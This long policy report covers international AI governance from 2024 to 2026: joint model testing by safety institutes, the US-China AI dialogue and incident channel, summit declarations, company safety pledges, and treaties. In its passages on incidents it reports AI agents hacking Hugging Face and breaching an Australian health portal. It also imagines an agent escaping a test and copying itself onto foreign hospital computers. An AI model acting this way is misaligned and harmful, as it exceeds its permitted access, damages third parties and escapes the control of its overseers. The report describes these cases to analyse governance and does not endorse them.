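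The guidance requires evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but lets them vary the instructions to measure each model's best performance. Two institutes could therefore follow it carefully and still get scores as far apart as those on the reading test in 2024. They would at least have records showing why, because the guidance also tells evaluators to keep full logs, compare automated grades with human ones and look for signs that a model has cheated or detected that it is being tested.

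The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, agents, how likely a model is to misbehave, or how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It would not apply to AISI's Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra or to the Frontier Model Forum's test of whether a model helps novices with a biological attack. It also does not explain how to interpret results. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next.

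### What it would take to accept another country's test

Mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's tests, would suit developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers do not want to arrange access separately for each institute or repeat tests that produce the same evidence. Institutes could also specialise, with one concentrating on biology, say, and another on how models work internally. But *Safer together* warns that a country might come to depend on a partner's tests and then lose access to them in a diplomatic dispute.

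The institutes would first need to use the same methods. The Network has made the most progress here, through shared software and written guidance, but mainly for the simpler tests.

The institutes would also need equal access to models, or at least enough access to repeat some of each other's work. All the models the Network has named in its exercises are open-weight, so any institute could get them. But AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release under its own voluntary arrangement with OpenAI, which does not give Kenya or France the right to check the result. Adan, Guest and Araujo warned that companies might be less willing to let an institute test their models if they knew it would share the findings widely.

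Secrecy is another obstacle, even between friendly institutes. An institute may withhold the techniques that bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, and its government may want to keep results about cyberattacks within existing intelligence partnerships. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested a secure channel like the one financial intelligence units use, but neither of the Network's 2026 documents sets one up. Canada's institute has since recommended that evaluators explain their methods openly while withholding details that could help an attacker.

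Two governments that already trust each other can overcome some of this. Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024 that included plans for a joint test of a public model and possible staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. By that November, AISI had run several joint tests with the US government. It also announced a partnership with Canada in its *Fourth progress report*. These arrangements depend on alliances much older than the institutes.

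Finally, each government would have to believe that a foreign institute would report a bad result about its own country's company. In the statement NIST released with the February consensus, CAISI promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for high scientific standards. Other institutes also serve their own governments, whether or not they say so. Beijing would therefore be unlikely to accept CAISI's word that an American model was within a limit, and Washington would be just as doubtful of a Chinese institute.

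Other industries deal with this by accrediting the testers. In many countries, a national body assesses laboratories and belongs to an international arrangement whose members accept each other's accreditations. The World Internet Conference report counts membership of such an arrangement as one sign that a country is ready for mutual recognition in AI. Membership shows that a country has a system for approving laboratories, but not that any of them can test a frontier model. The Network has no comparable way to assess its own members.

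### A first step or a way around limits

Supporters of the Network can use the exercises to make a good case that governments must learn to measure something the same way before they can limit it. In 2024, three friendly institutes could not agree on a model's score in school mathematics until they had compared their code. If they had first discovered the discrepancy while investigating a suspected breach, each might have accused the others of bad faith. By the second exercise, they knew to agree on the software in advance.

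This argument applies to limits on what models can do. A cap on training compute would depend on counting chips and operations, so governments could agree on one without settling how to grade an answer in Telugu. They would still need good tests later to decide whether loosening the cap was safe.

A more sceptical reading is that the members agreed on methods because they avoided the question of limits. None of the eight points would require a developer to change or delay a model. In 2025 the members declined to draw conclusions about release, and in 2026 they left the interpretation of results out of their guidance. Adan, Guest and Araujo had recommended something similar from the start, arguing that how much risk to accept is a question of values best left outside the Network.

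This is largely true, but avoiding limits probably also kept the Network together. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, yet that December it hosted the Network's meeting. If the Network had tried to set limits, it might have lost its most important member. The drawback is that it has tested cooperation only where it is easiest, among countries that are mostly allies and on models that are mostly public.

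Rivals would also find it hard to copy the way the institutes resolved their differences. The three teams in the first exercise sent each other their code and the model's full answers. If Aldia and Berun disagreed about whether a model could break into a hardened network, the same exchange would give Berun a record of how to do it. Rivals could still practise on a harmless test and a public model, as the Network did in 2024. China would not have to join the Network to try this, because the guidance is public. American and Chinese testers could both apply it to Kimi K3 and compare their scores.

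## US–China talks and warnings about AI incidents

A joint test of Kimi K3 would suit the official dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the US side in the preparatory talks, hopes to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing models before release. The two governments also promised to create a channel for AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how it will work. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what a developer may build.

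### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi made more progress themselves when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made that promise about their own weapons in 2022, but China had not. The Lima statement did not provide for inspections or cover other weapons.

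AI returned to the leaders' agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Lim and Kok, they discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. They did agree to build a relationship of "strategic stability", which the two governments then described differently. Liu writes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington advertised deals, while Beijing advertised a doctrine.

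In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a US–China relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese text in September added "respect" before those terms. Foreign minister Wang Yi said this included respect for each country's development path, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Beijing could cite respect for its development path to oppose chip controls or a cap on AI training.

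Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators distrusted Washington's motives when news of a planned dialogue came out in July. They said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected tighter controls to follow.

On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing had agreed. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, would not confirm it and suggested asking the department responsible, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost.

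The dialogue and the incident channel were confirmed at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, 28 months after the Geneva talks. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them seventh. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme and handle their differences properly, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*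 (2026). In that account, Bessent still described the incident channel as something he hoped to build.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but that disputes over chips and export controls remained open. On the same day they spent more than an hour with Vladimir Putin, discussing nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (Associated Press, 2026). Russia was not a party to the Lima statement, so a three-way version would be an obvious next step.

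The two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects that meeting to settle the planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, so tariffs will take up much of it. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami.

### What both governments confirm

Each government publishes its own account of a summit, and a promise that appears in only one of them is easier to abandon.

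| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| A dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Confirmed, as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Confirmed, as the "AI Dialogue" |
| A channel for incidents (September 2026) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Both sides will call AI "super intelligence" (September 2026) | White House reports it | Official text uses "AI" throughout |
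| Exchange of testing methods (November 2026) | Bessent expects it | Not in the September text or the Shenzhen report |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent reports it | Not in the Shenzhen report |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House as promising a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". The disagreement over names is mostly trivial, but anyone who read the American phrase in the usual sense of superintelligence could argue that no incident so far has qualified.

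The military promise matters much more. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention armed forces. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington two months earlier, when nobody claimed a military agreement.

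Bessent may therefore have mistaken a general remark for a military commitment. Or Xi may have made the commitment in private and preferred not to publish it. Until Beijing confirms it, the agreement rests on one American official's description.

That description also changed during the interview. Bessent's first version covered "any" military decision, but he later said only that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. If a general ordered an attack using drones that pick their own targets, this would break the first version but comply with the second. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on an AI-generated list is involved in the decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

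The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower and much clearer. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which very few people can make. Both governments published the statement, but neither can check what the other's command system does.

### What a useful warning would contain

The incident channel is the only new arrangement in 2026 that might have to work in an emergency. Its use would depend largely on what counts as an incident. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of "serious" ones, but the official texts include neither condition. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

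A recent case shows why a definition is needed. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting on its own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Both companies are American, so the US government might have considered it a domestic matter. But Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face, and they would have wanted to know quickly whether the agents had altered anything.

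Neither government has publicly named an office to send or receive warnings. Economic officials prepared the agreement, and they are unlikely to be able to interpret an AI agent's logs at short notice. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, saw another gap in that companies have no part in the channel. A company's engineers will usually be the first to know about an incident. California requires incident reports within 15 days, but they go to the state rather than the federal government.

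A warning that took days to send would often come too late. An agent that matched GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest test run could get through four networks like the British institute's, one after another, in the day an official might spend getting permission to call Beijing.

Deciding what to disclose is the hardest part. Suppose an agent escapes from a company in Aldia during a test and starts copying itself onto hospital computers in Berun. Berun's security staff see an intrusion coming from Aldia and suspect an attack. For its warning to be useful, Aldia should tell them that its government did not order the intrusion, and explain which machines the agent has reached, how to recognise it and how it gets in.

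The last item may be a software flaw that nobody has repaired. If Aldia reveals the flaw, Berun can protect its hospitals, but Berun's spies can also use it against Aldia. Aldia could instead tell Berun to disconnect certain machines and keep the flaw secret until a repair is ready. This would prevent much of the damage, though Berun would have to take Aldia's account largely on trust.

Berun also has to consider that a government behind a deliberate attack would send the same message. Aldia would be easier to believe if it shut the agent down at once, let Berun's experts question the company's engineers, and had a record of accurate warnings. A channel that the two sides use regularly for minor incidents would therefore be more useful in a crisis than one they keep for disasters.

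### The hotline and the nuclear accident agreements

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The following June, the two governments agreed to install a direct line. It carried text rather than speech so that each side could translate carefully and think before answering. Their memorandum specified the equipment and the cable route but did not require either side to send anything.

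A 1971 agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war established that duty and settled most of the questions that remain open for AI.

| Question | US–Soviet agreement of 1971 | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war | "AI incidents", with no public definition |
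| Who exchanges it? | The two governments, mainly over the hotline | Not public |
| How fast? | Immediately | Not public |
| What must the sender disclose? | That the incident has occurred; either side may ask for more | Not public |
| What must the sender do next? | Try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it | Not public |

The two governments may have settled some of these points in private, but secret rules are of little use to the companies and hospitals that would have to supply the information or act on it.

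Nuclear weapons also made notification easier, because governments owned and counted all of them. Civilian reactors are a closer comparison for AI. In April 1986 the Soviet Union did not tell other countries about the explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish monitors had picked up the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that may spread radiation across borders, and to report its time, place and nature. An AI agent gives off no radiation for other countries to detect, and most of the evidence of an incident may be in the logs of the company that built the agent.

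A line is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese government was angry and did not want to talk, and it might well feel the same way after an American AI system damaged something in China.

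Another problem is that an incident involving armed forces could fall under either the AI channel or the planned military memorandum. Having two lines could help if one fails, as long as the people at each end know which to use.

### Two cases without a treaty

Governments and companies already share information about AI incidents and discoveries across borders, though no treaty requires them to. Two cases from 2026 show who does and doesn't receive it.

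In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Few foreign governments have better connections to Washington than Australia's. Australia is an ally, shares intelligence with the United States and belongs to the Network of testing institutes, yet it received no warning of the breach for about three months. A government-to-government line could have carried a warning only if the American government had known about the breach and thought it worth passing on. In cases like this, requiring the company to tell the victim's government directly would help more than adding another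 line between governments. ABC News reports that OpenAI itself called in September for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats.

The second case went more smoothly for the countries that heard about it. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, says they told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. The US government briefed Britain, and The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British cybersecurity agency judged the discovery new and valid. The weaknesses were in algorithms now in use, but the agency saw no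 immediate threat.

Secrecy was sensible because a full description would have helped attackers before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems. Still, the information was shared only among parties that trusted each other, and the weakness was not confined to them. Banks and ministries in countries that nobody briefed may depend on the same algorithms. It is not publicly known whether Washington told Beijing anything in private.

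The new channel probably would not cover such a discovery, because "incident" is an odd word for a case where no system malfunctioned and nobody was harmed. A government that learns how to break widely used cryptography gains a way to read its rivals' messages, so it has a reason to keep the discovery secret for as long as that advantage lasts. Warnings about accidents are easier to promise, since an accident usually gives the government responsible no such advantage.

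### Talks between experts

Scientists, former officials and company staff from the two countries also meet unofficially. These meetings are useful because the participants can't commit their governments to anything, so they can discuss an idea without having to defend it as policy.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Sun's centre at Tsinghua have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its output includes a shared glossary, which is useful because the two governments still can't agree on what to call the technology. In 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts twice in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed these meetings in January 2024 and reported that officials in Washington, London and Beijing had known about them.

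The International Dialogues on AI Safety have gone furthest in proposing limits on AI. They bring together leading Western and Chinese computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, two years before Trump and Xi agreed on a channel.

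The scientists who attend such meetings are mostly those who already worry about the risks, and a Beijing professor's signature is weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership would accept. Outsiders also cannot trace the incident channel back to any one of these groups. But Chinese academics often advise their government, and their published views show what they can safely recommend. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Specialists in a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were more doubtful about the new channels for consultation.

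Experts could now do some of the work the governments have left undone. American and Chinese members of a small group could separately decide which of 20 past incidents, including the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, deserved a warning. Their disagreements would show where a definition was needed, and neither government would have to reveal secrets.

### Does talking lead to limits?

Supporters of the dialogue think it can build the trust that a later limit would need. George Chen of The Asia Group expects substantive talks only once that trust exists, with harder subjects such as AI weapons left for future meetings. Sun sees less need to wait, because he thinks an alert system requires the two sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities, which they can do while distrusting each other. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press (*China and the U.S. agree*, 2026)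 that regular contact between officials could make stability less dependent on the two leaders. That would be useful, since the US president will be out of office by early 2029.

Critics worry that the talks give both governments something to announce while the AI race continues. Trump agreed to the alert system in September, but during the same visit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Harjani thinks the channel is easy to achieve but expects little change in the competition. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip curbs as a test of how long the goodwill will last.

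The Cold War offers some support to each side. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. They signed the accident agreement in September 1971 and agreed to their first limits on strategic missiles in May 1972. But fear left by the Cuban crisis probably produced both the hotline and the test ban, so the hotline may not have led to the test ban. And by common estimates, the Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly tripled between 1963 and 1971, while the hotline was working.

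The criticism that dialogue replaces limits seems overstated for now, because there is little sign that either president would have accepted a limit without the talks. That could change if a serious incident created public demand for a cap on training, since both leaders could then easily promise more talks instead. A channel for reporting incidents would also not prepare them to verify a cap, because a government can report every accident honestly without revealing the size of its training runs.

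It should become clear fairly soon whether the channel is more than an announcement. In Miami the two governments could name the offices at each end and send a test message. This would take almost no effort and require no concession on chips. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, often with passages from literature.

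## Declarations and treaties among many countries

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia learn that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal, but an agreement among many countries might have. Governments have written several such agreements since 2023, but the one with the most signatories has the weakest commitments. The United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed that agreement, a declaration on AI, in New Delhi in February 2026. The text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions risk.

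### Why wide agreements tend to be weak

When states decide by consensus, their agreement can be no stricter than the least willing state will accept. The others could leave that state out and make stricter commitments among themselves, but in AI the least willing states may be the ones that build the strongest models.

Suppose Aldia develops 70 per cent of the world's frontier models and would accept limits of strength 1 on a scale of 10. Berun develops 20 per cent and would accept strength 3. Fifty other states develop the remaining 10 per cent and would accept strength 8.

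| Who joins | Strictest limit all would accept | Share of frontier models covered | Strength × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Everyone except Aldia | 3 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Only the fifty other states | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |

The three agreements achieve about the same, because smaller groups adopt stricter rules but cover less AI development. Multiplying strictness by coverage is a crude measure, and it probably overstates what the smaller groups achieve. If one uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, an agreement that leaves out 70 per cent of development may do very little to prevent it.

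The strength of the agreement depends far more on what Aldia will accept than on how many countries sign. If Aldia accepted 3 instead of 1, the agreement among all the countries would be three times as strong. The fifty other states build few models but buy many, and they could refuse to buy from companies that stay outside the agreement. In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France similarly argued that access to markets should depend on accepting a set of safety principles, according to UN News' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

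### Four summits

| Summit | Who backed the main text | US | China | Main promise on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | A shared scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Proposals for shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | No new limit or threshold |
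| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | None |

Governments kept the promise they made at Bletchley. Britain commissioned the report with the other signatories' support and presented an interim version in Seoul six months later, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The report became a series, which Bengio and colleagues continued in 2026. The promise was easy to keep because no government has to act on the report. China signed the Bletchley declaration but did not join the governments that backed a narrower plan there to test models before release.

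The summits came closest to setting a limit in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that the signatories agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The signatories would decide when a model's abilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards, for example by helping someone make a chemical weapon or by letting the model evade human oversight. They aimed to have proposals to discuss by the next summit. China sent officials to Seoul but does not appear among the signatories.

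The Paris summit adopted no such thresholds. Its declaration dealt mostly with access to AI, sustainability and the public interest. Britain declined to sign, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration covers skills, energy use, science and affordable access. On security, it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who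 campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" (Dawn, 2026). At the summit, the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI, but the United States still endorsed the declaration.

The summits' record fits the trade-off, but the number of countries doesn't fully explain it. Seoul had almost as many signatories as Bletchley and went further. Between Seoul and Paris, Americans elected a president who opposed much of the safety agenda, and France broadened the summit to cover investment and adoption. Those changes might have stopped work on thresholds even with only ten countries involved. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

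### What the companies did

Sixteen companies made their own promises in Seoul, and four more joined later. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that each company promised to set its own threshold for intolerable risk, publish it before the Paris summit, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. The last promise amounts to a conditional pause, which is more than any government offered at the four summits.

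Twelve of the companies eventually published a safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published none by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These included Mistral, France's leading developer, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu). The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents on narrower subjects. At the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), which tracks companies' promises, had found that most signatories fell short of at least one part of the pledge.

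Companies' promises to pause near dangerous thresholds have fared worse. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index of companies' safety practices found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped theirs, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is a campaign group and has a reason to judge the companies harshly, but Anthropic does not deny changing its commitment.

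An earlier set of pledges has a similarly mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 per cent. The scores were based on public information, so a company that protects its weights well but doesn't describe how would score badly. A foreign government would have the same difficulty telling whether a company is careless or just doesn't disclose its precautions.

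Companies have been more willing to publish safety policies than to commit to pausing development, presumably because a policy takes little effort and they could lose their lead by pausing. The policies still had some effect, since many large developers already had a framework to adapt when California's SB 53 required them to publish one. Some had started on theirs before the Seoul summit, so not all of this effect is due to the summit.

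By 2026, the pledges companies made at summits had moved further away from limits on AI. One of their two pledges in New Delhi was to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*.

### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations.

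A state that joins the treaty must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must assess risks, give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights and, where the context requires it, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It must also consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. For other private companies, the state can apply the same rules or choose its own measures. American negotiators wanted that choice, which made the treaty easier for the United States to sign but weakened it for all parties.

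The Convention exempts most of what a pause would have to cover. It does not apply to national defence. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. Aldia could therefore join, train a model for its army and keep a stronger one inside a company's laboratory, all without breaking the treaty.

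The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Ratification usually requires approval from a country's legislature. By the end of 2025, more than a dozen states had signed the Convention, but not enough had ratified it. The Trump administration is very unlikely to ratify it, so the concessions to the United States may have secured only its signature.

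Treaties can take effect much faster. The nuclear accident convention that followed Chernobyl entered into force in October 1986, a month after governments adopted it. It needed the consent of only three states. A treaty on AI could also start with a few ratifications, but it would not slow any training runs unless countries with frontier developers were among those that ratified it.

### The UN and countries without frontier developers

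The strength of the United Nations, unlike that of a small treaty group, is that nearly every state belongs to it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 expert members, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither has regulatory power. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

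Pouget and colleagues had warned that a single report could not satisfy everyone. Including more governments gives the findings more authority but makes the work slower and less focused. On climate change, representatives of 195 states approve each summary line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues proposed a broad UN report that governments would help to write, and a separate annual report on advanced AI by independent scientists. The UN chose independent experts for its own panel, which has let the panel work quickly. In September 2026 it warned that safeguards were "unravelling", only two months after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. But governments can more easily ignore a warning they did not help to write.

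The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The second is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, according to United Nations in India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. UN News reports that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Interest is growing. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, up from three in 2017.

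On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop it within a year. In the formal call that UN News quotes, he asked them only to "begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

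Many of the countries at that summit have no frontier developer to restrain. They want both protection from other countries' models and more AI of their own. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. Participants also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build and test AI.

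These demands could slow negotiations, because a government that fears missing out on AI may see a cap on training as a way of keeping it behind. They also give richer states something to trade. A regional pool could be far too small to train a frontier model, and inspectors would know where it was. If Aldia and Berun paid for such pools in return for signatures and chip registries, they would have fewer unknown chip owners to worry about. Barbados could get Mottley's off switch without a treaty by demanding it as a condition of sale. The switch would cover only the models Barbados buys, so it would not protect the country from an agent that breaks in from abroad.

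### What Washington refuses

President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. But his government has endorsed the New Delhi declaration, stayed in the Network of testing institutes, and agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China. It seems willing to join arrangements that leave the final decision to the US government, but not institutions that could overrule it.

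That would rule out an agency with power over American companies, but it might not rule out inspections. The United States let Soviet inspectors into its missile bases under treaties that gave it the same rights, with no UN body in charge. An AI treaty with many members might be easier for an American president to accept if it relied on the main powers to inspect each other.

Military AI is a further difficulty because China, Russia and other military powers also want to keep their freedom of action there. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014, and in 2023 Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2026 he was still asking them to start negotiating one, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Exempting armed forces from a limit on advanced AI would attract more signatures, but a developer could then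 try to escape the limit by finding a military customer, since the same general-purpose model can serve a hospital or an army.

### Competing places to negotiate

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to share AI more fairly, especially with developing countries. Three days earlier, the United States had published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The United States is unlikely to accept limits set by an organisation in Shanghai, and China has little reason to trust a group of American allies. Having several forums also lets a government that dislikes the terms in one claim that it prefers the talks in another.

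European governments have tried to act without the United States or China. On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched a statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before deployment, and for UN members to explore a new institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries, and neither power was among them.

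Macron brought companies into a second statement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omitted one of the companies, Japan's Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

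The two European statements show another side of the trade-off. The September text, which only political leaders signed, calls for mandatory testing, while the November text, which developers also signed, asks developers to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". In return, the companies promised to have a way to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. That would be useful in a pause, though the Paris Call does not say when anyone must use it. Its signatories also commit in principle to an alert system between governments, but the text does not create one, and they agree only to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

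The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the Call sets no shared risk limits and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. The companies' signatures partly make up for the United States' absence, since OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the strongest models. But they would have no legal duty to keep their commitments if Google pulled ahead. The industry is also divided over whether to slow down. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

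After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain hopes to bring the absent powers in through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. In a speech that the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November, Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

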